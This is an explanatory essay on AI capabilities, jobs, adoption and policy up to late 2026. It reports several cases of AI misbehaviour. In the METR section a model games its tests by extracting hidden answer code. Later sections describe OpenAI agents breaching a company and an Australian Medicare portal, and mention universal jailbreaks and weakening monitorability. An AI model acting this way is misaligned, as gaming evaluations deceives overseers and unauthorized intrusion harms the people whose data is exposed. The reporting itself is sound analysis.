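Programming is the office job that AI has changed most, so large productivity gains should appear there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is an impressive result, but it comes from a single company, and developers told to double their output may split their work into smaller pull requests. The share reversed also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

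MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a finding by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In the extreme case, a team that used to produce 100 units of code and 10 releases would now produce 280 units and 13 releases. Like reading scans in radiology, writing code is a large part of the job but does not determine how quickly the whole job gets done. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fit it into the rest of the product.

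Downloads did not rise to match the releases, which is a worse sign for programmers. If people wanted much more software than they had, cheaper programming would create work, as cheaper scans did for radiologists. But few people download the extra programs, which suggests that demand may not grow fast enough. However, downloads leave out the software that companies write for their own use, and writing it is a large share of programmers' work.

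### If AI could do the whole job

All these figures come from a period in which AI did parts of jobs and people did the rest. They can't tell us what would happen if AI did whole jobs, because the demand needed to keep everyone employed rises very steeply as the human share of the work shrinks:

| Human time that AI saves on each case | Growth in demand that keeps everyone employed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
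| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 100% | No growth is enough |

Demand sometimes grows that much. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen describes how nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, while the number of American weavers increased. Output must therefore have grown more than fiftyfold. Most people had owned very few clothes, and they bought many more once cloth was cheap. An economist studying weavers in 1880 would have had decades of good data showing that automation created weaving jobs. But in the twentieth century people had enough clothes, the machines kept improving, and textile jobs disappeared.

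Radiologists could be in the same position now. Their numbers might grow for another ten years and then fall quickly if AI could handle a case from the doctor's request to the final report, and if the law allowed it. The drop in entry-level hiring could also reverse. Companies may have cut junior hiring because they expect AI to improve, and would have to start hiring again if it didn't.

Weavers' children could also find office work, which the power loom couldn't do. An AI that could do whole jobs in most fields would leave people fewer fields to move into, and its price would limit what they could earn in the remaining jobs. Herpfer makes an exception for this case, as he thinks most jobs are reasonably safe "in the medium run" only as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to AGI.

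## How fast is AI improving, and how fast is it being adopted?

An AI that could do whole jobs would have to complete long tasks without help, and AI is improving at this very quickly. In late 2025, the best model on the most closely watched test succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. A year later, the best models succeeded about as often at tasks that take a working week. Employers are adopting AI much more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use it, and most employees who use it at work don't use it every day.

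### How METR measures a time horizon

Five hours and a working week are examples of a "time horizon". This is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

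METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers measure time horizons. They start with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. They pay professionals to do most of the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the rest, they use experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, the researchers fit a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

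The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the AI would succeed at 33% of 80-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A 50% horizon is therefore most useful where people can easily check the work and try again, as they often can with software.

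A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours. The AI is usually several times faster at tasks it can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the AI is much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

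Even if AI can complete a task that METR timed at a week, that doesn't mean it can do a week of someone's job. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. An experienced employee who knows the project might finish much faster. Real work also involves colleagues, unclear instructions and results that a computer can't score.

### The latest figures

The estimates became less certain as the models improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that many of those relied on guesses of how long humans would take instead of measured times. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

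In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how the researchers counted cheating attempts. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

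In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. The new test includes much longer tasks, though the times people would need for them are again estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

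Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. In January, METR (2026) put it at 196.5 days since 2019, but at 130.8 days for models released since 2023. A later fit for the recent period gave 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The November figure of about 110 days is near the fast end of that interval, so the trend may have sped up again or may just look different on the new test.

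Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave about a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November it had reached about 40 hours.

### Extrapolating the trend

The table shows how the horizon would grow from an assumed 40 hours in November 2026 if it kept doubling at the recent rate or at the average rate since 2019. A working week is taken as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000.

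| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | About 400 hours (10 weeks) | About 145 hours (3.5 weeks) |
| November 2028 | About 4,100 hours (2 years) | About 520 hours (13 weeks) |
| November 2029 | About 41,000 hours (20 years) | About 1,900 hours (11 months) |

After three years, the two projections differ by a factor of 22, although both growth rates come from the same kind of data. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November 2026 was only 20 hours, AI would reach each level one doubling later, a delay of 3.6 or 6.5 months depending on the growth rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay each level by two doublings on the curve described above.

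Neither column is a forecast. The trend could slow if training runs become too expensive, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The largest figures have little practical meaning, because nobody can time several people on a task that takes 20 years.

### Indexes and tests that are too easy

Time horizons cover a narrow set of skills. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to cover more by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so doing well on a hard test raises a model's score more. It can also compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But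 on software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

Such an index can rank models, but it is a poor guide to whether progress is accelerating. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A rise from 150 to 155 might be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 160 to 165. His objection also applies to time horizons, even though hours are a real unit. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but intelligence may not have, because going from a 20-hour horizon to a 40-hour one may take more or less added ability than going from one hour to two.

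Tests also stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. A model twice as good could hardly score higher, and the last percent or two may reflect faulty questions. Scores this high give only a minimum for what the model can do, and later progress can't be measured until someone writes a harder test. METR had this problem with Opus 4.6. When a model fails only a few tasks, those few determine where the curve falls, which is why the upper limit was as high as 66 hours.

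### Two results in mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no maximum score. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these points lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

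Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

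Nobody could read all that, so volunteers checked it by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Because a computer can accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, the volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library. They then ran the proof through several checking programs, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument. They worked from an inert copy in case the original contained code that could interfere with the checks.

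Such care is necessary when AI writes the code. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that many of the papers with Lean code hadn't yet been systematically tested in this way.

The other result concerned a theorem that mathematicians had already proved, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 26, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the whole proof in Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines of code. They found 34 noteworthy places where the published record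 needed repair, along with many misprints. For comparison, Georges Gonthier and his colleagues spent six years, until 2012, producing a computer-checked proof of one early part of the classification, which had originally taken up 255 pages.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a model's practice answers. It is a fair test of how far AI can go when such checking is possible, and AI has gone further than most people expected. Quanta Magazine reported another example from September, when OpenAI announced that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce a singularity, a point at which the fluid moves infinitely fast. That settled a long-running debate among mathematicians.

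### Work that a computer can't mark

AI does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

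Other evaluators found the same weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers produced by leading AI agents. The paper describes a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

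*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google about AI's use in their own work with horizons projected from test scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI found in practice and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would amount to about five doublings, so at the recent rate AI would reach a given level in real work only about 18 months after reaching it on tests. But Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, the tests exaggerate the speed of progress as well as its level. His comparison uses projections rather than METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from errors in the projections.

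### How many people and companies use AI

Americans took up generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) faster than they took up personal computers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, about 20% used a personal computer. But people used AI for only around 6% of all working hours.

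In 2026, AI use at work was widespread but usually not daily. A quarter of businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in Lichtenberg's report on Goldman Sachs's layoff count. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

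Half of employees use AI but only a quarter of businesses do, partly because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a hospital chain as one business each. In a town with nine five-person shops that don't use AI and a 55-person factory that does, 10% of businesses use it but 55% of employees work for one that does. Some employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge, and the employee figure includes people who use it only a few times a year. The Census Bureau's older figures, which were around 10% in 2025, aren't directly comparable with the current one because it used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function.

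Use is also a poor measure of results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. One reason may be that AI increases activity more than finished output. It raised programmers' coding activity far more than the number of programs they released. Companies could also be passing savings on to customers through lower prices, which would help the public without raising profit.

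### Why adoption takes longer

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will be useful soon, thinks people confuse several speeds of technological change. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says a research idea takes ten to twenty years or more to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. Hype spreads even faster, as when advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within months. Wide deployment typically takes another twenty years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of large-scale deployment.

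His example of deployment is the driverless car. He first attended a talk in 1987 about one driving on a German freeway, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. When he took a Waymo recently, it dropped him at the wrong place despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Brooks considers it normal for AI test scores to rise rapidly while offices change slowly, because the two belong to different stages. But his fifty-year timescale looks too rigid. Shipping containers, one of his own examples, first went to sea in 1956, and by the early 1980s most trading countries had ports that could handle them. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". The historical record supports his suspicion but doesn't rule out an exception. Individuals have taken up AI rapidly, which is some evidence for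 the reader's view.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the delay more fully. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that spreads through society as other tools have, rather than as something like a new species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and users learn what the products are good for and change how they work. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, most of all where mistakes can kill people. One program that many American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

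Electric power shows why the last stage is slow. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they didn't reach half until around 1920. The economist Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, so its owner gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work, which required new buildings and managers who knew how to run them. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its hourly fees and chains of approval may be at the same early stage.

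In their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will set the pace of change. They criticize those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps with more testing by computer. The delay is therefore partly a choice, and a country could shorten it by changing its rules.

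### Could AI shorten the delay itself?

People had to improve and install the technologies in all these precedents, but AI might do some of both itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automated AI research would compress many years of progress into months, which would be the beginning of an intelligence explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for signs of this inside a leading company. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Outsiders will find the evidence hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

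Faster research alone would widen the gap between capability and adoption, because better models would arrive before companies had learned to use the old ones. To shorten the delay, AI also has to make adoption easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it would. Today's tools require a company to reorganize its work around them, but an AI that could join video calls, read the company's files and use its software could start much as a new remote employee does. Companies might then skip years of partial adoption.

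This is the best reason to doubt Brooks's fifty years, and it applies most clearly to work done entirely on a computer. An AI employee could connect old databases and write its own instructions, but it could not speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years or make an insurer accept a risk. It would also need the judgment that the models in the METR and Epoch tests still lacked, because a new employee has to work out what matters without a computer grading each step.

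AI can also spread without every existing company adapting, because a new firm can organize itself around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Similarly, new factories could make full use of electric motors before owners rebuilt the old ones. This could happen quickly in advertising or software, where anyone can start a business, and more slowly in banking or medicine, where a newcomer needs a license. Surveys of existing companies would be slow to detect the change. So far, McKinsey's figure shows no sign that AI is speeding up its own adoption. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed flat while the time horizon grew about eightfold in a year.

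## Are people, laws and safeguards keeping up?

Slow adoption gives people time to prepare for AI, but by late 2026 they had used that time with mixed results. The US government had reacted to new models within weeks, but by pressuring companies rather than passing a law. The European Union had passed a law and then postponed its most demanding part. Safety researchers had made AI systems more difficult to misuse, but were finding that the newest ones were harder to oversee.

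### Where the idea of falling behind comes from

The sociologist William Ogburn called this problem "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material culture, such as machines and buildings, usually changes first, and that the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adjust to it change later. One of his examples was workplace accidents. By about 1870 American factories and railroads were injuring large numbers of workers, but an injured worker still had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault, a rule better suited to small workshops than to steel mills. States didn't begin passing effective compensation laws until around 1910, so for forty years workers and their families bore most of the cost of these injuries.

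Alvin Toffler applied a similar idea to individuals. In *Future Shock* (1970) he argued that people become ill and disoriented when they face "too much change in too short a time". He relied on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to life events (100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for a marriage) and found that people with high totals fell ill more often. But the link was weak. Among more than 2,000 American sailors, the correlation between recent changes and later illness was about 0.12, so the changes accounted for only 1% to 2% of the differences in illness. Studying events such as divorce is also a poor way to measure the effects of new technology.

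David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why even a watchful government may act too late. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming". The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a recent version of this problem. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to notice and quick to correct, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

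AI models differ a lot in how easily they can be withdrawn. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in a day. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can recall the model.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote about the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He blamed the gap on slower legislatures, agencies and courts as well as on faster technology. For example, a 1986 American law let investigators read e-mail more than 180 days old without a search warrant, since storage was expensive and a message left on a server that long looked abandoned. Within twenty years people were keeping their mail indefinitely. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to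 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Congress had thirty years to update the law, so how fast e-mail changed can't be the main reason it failed.

### What is wrong with the word "lag"

Critics of Ogburn object that "lag" implies that technology leads and society follows, although people decide which technologies to fund and permit. The American government funded much of the early research on AI and now restricts which countries can buy the most advanced chips. Ogburn conceded in a 1957 article that the leading change need not be technological. The objection still applies to the claim that the law must "catch up" with AI, which treats AI's direction as fixed when laws can also change it.

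The word "lag" also implies that everyone knows what the right adjustment would be. A truck drivers' union might say the law had caught up once it required a human in every cab, while a driverless-truck company would say it had fallen further behind. A claim that the law lags is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says which law is missing.

Some delay is useful because people learn from it. Institutions that adapt quickly can adapt to the wrong thing. Medicare, for example, paid extra for early mammogram software that turned out not to find more cancers.

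These objections are a reason to ask narrower questions than whether society is keeping up. Does a government have the power to stop a dangerous release? Are the laws it has passed in force? Do companies know the rules? Can developers tell what their systems are doing?

### The American release framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump had promised not to burden AI companies with regulation, but on June 2 he signed an executive order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access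 to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality, and restored them on July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The government approved a broad release on July 8, according to Axios.

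The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does by itself. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its argument is strong in OpenAI's case. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, had planned an open launch but waited 12 days until officials agreed to one. The center accepts that the government may sometimes need to block a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the president can do this alone and in secret, and could favor a company in which his family had invested.

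Officials finished the framework at the start of August but didn't publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, says the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, though Allen describes it as covering models whose code the developers keep private. If that is right, the framework leaves out models with public code, which, unlike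 private ones, can't be withdrawn after release.

The legal basis also looks weak. A June article in Just Security argued that a president can't impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. But a court can only rule if somebody sues, and a company that needs approval for its next model has good reason not to. Anthropic, however, has been willing to fight the Defense Department in court over a separate matter.

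The pacing problem doesn't describe this episode well, because the government acted quickly. It had an order within about two months of the Mythos announcement and used its powers ten days later. It did this by skipping steps that slow legislation, including hearings, votes and published rules. So companies have to guess what officials will allow, a situation Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy".

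Congress fits Marchant's description much better. In mid-September, after a summer of AI break-ins, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. The Democrats then won the midterm elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies in 2027 and tells its clients to prepare for them. New laws are less certain. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill has to survive a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of both chambers. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes that this will produce a light law, but it could just as easily produce none.

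### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to write general rules for AI in advance. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose, with the strictest duties for uses such as hiring. ChatGPT, released 19 months later, has no single purpose, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024. They could do this only because the act was still unfinished, which is an argument for some delay.

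The strictest duties, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples include software that analyzes CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

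| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 act | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
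| Duties for high-risk systems inside products such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards, which were supposed to turn the act's general requirements into concrete procedures. A rule that a hiring system must be accurate, for example, doesn't tell a company how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. Europe's standards bodies should have finished the standards in 2025. Companies also wanted the delay for their own reasons, and in July 2025 more than 40 heads of large European firms had asked for a two-year pause.

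The growth in AI's abilities during the 16-month delay is a poor measure of harm to job applicants. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow more than twentyfold in that time. But biased software that sorts CVs doesn't get worse when other models become able to do a week's programming, and European laws against discrimination already apply to it. The delay matters more if employers buy many such systems before December 2027 and then find them expensive to replace, as Collingridge would have predicted.

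The same amendment also tightened some rules. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it added the new bans in the table. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Legislators found it easier to ban a specific abuse that everyone could recognize than to define good practice for every bank and employer.

### Can developers still oversee their systems?

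Laws and review periods are of limited use if nobody can tell what a model is doing. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Because the same group has tracked these properties across successive models, this is evidence that the gap is widening, not just that readiness is low. The decline is also worrying for regulators, who depend on the same oversight methods when they test a model before its release.

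Protection against misuse, by contrast, has improved. When the UK government announced the institute's first report on AI trends, it said that testers had needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it without spending those hours. So the safeguards deter casual misuse much better than they stop a determined expert.

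These two findings can both be true because the safeguards protect against different dangers. A refusal to help with a cyberattack protects people from a malicious user, but not from an agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Defenses that AI has strengthened

AI has also greatly reduced the labor that some protective work takes. Software engineers normally look for flaws by testing a program on a sample of inputs. They can't test every input, since an input of just 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴⁰ different values. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. But these proofs have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

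In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on October 22, 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

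Anthropic has an interest in making Claude look useful for security, but a computer can check the proofs whatever Anthropic's motives. The proofs' main weakness is how little they cover. A program that never has a memory error might still send a patient's records to the wrong doctor if nobody thought to rule that out. And 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, so how quickly that number grows matters more than its current size.

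Repairs also have to reach the people who need them. Trump's June order told the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to check reported software flaws and coordinate the fixes. It also asked officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. These priorities are sensible because a small hospital with no security staff may leave a known flaw open for months, while a large software company can have AI look for flaws every night.

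### A conference rewrites its rules

Institutions that evaluate people's work have had to adapt as well. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the most prestigious conferences in theoretical computer science, and a paper there can help a young researcher get a job. Reviewers used to assume that anyone who proved a difficult theorem understood it. According to the committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

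The committee lets both authors and reviewers use AI, but it made submitting a paper take more effort and put the author's reputation at greater risk. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so any colleague can see careless work that conferences usually keep confidential.

The new rules haven't kept submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November, about twice as many as recent conferences received. At three reviews per paper, that means about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. AI can help reviewers check proofs, but reviewers still have to decide which results deserve attention. The videos may help more with honesty than with workload, because someone has to watch them. An author can also rehearse an explanation that an AI has written, so a live conversation would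 be a harder test. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, November 2026) describes a similar proposal for hiring from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider all of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but no more than three from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them.

Whatever the rules achieve, the committee produced them in time for the next conference because it needed nobody else's agreement and because the rules are an experiment that next year's committee can drop. Collingridge recommended decisions like this, which are easy to make and reverse. Parliaments can do the same to some extent, for example by passing laws that expire unless renewed.

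Biologists and the US government once put safeguards on a new technology before any disaster had happened. In 1974 Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created a dangerous germ. Researchers discussed precautions at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines the following year. It relaxed them later as the experiments turned out to be safer than feared. This was easier than restraining AI development today, because few laboratories could do the work and most American ones depended on government grants, while AI companies have their own money and are afraid of being overtaken.

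Other institutions have also been unprepared for AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. Laws on data breaches mostly require the organization that holds the data to report a break-in, and it can't report one that it hasn't noticed. Legislators had little reason to require reports from intruders, because criminals wouldn't file them. An AI company might report a breach by its own agent if the law set a deadline, so this gap would be fairly easy to close.

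### What the polls measure

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%.

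The center surveyed members of a panel that it recruits at random, rather than relying on volunteers. The margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. A perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.1 points, but the center's is wider because pollsters have to give some respondents extra weight to make the sample match the population. Even so, the true figure is very probably a clear majority.

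Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found almost the same share, 63%, in February, but 16% of its respondents said they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly", compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. YouGov got 71% in May from a similar question. These polls show that worry is widespread, but differences in wording could hide a real rise or fall, so they can't show how worry changed during 2026, including after the summer's break-ins and resignations.

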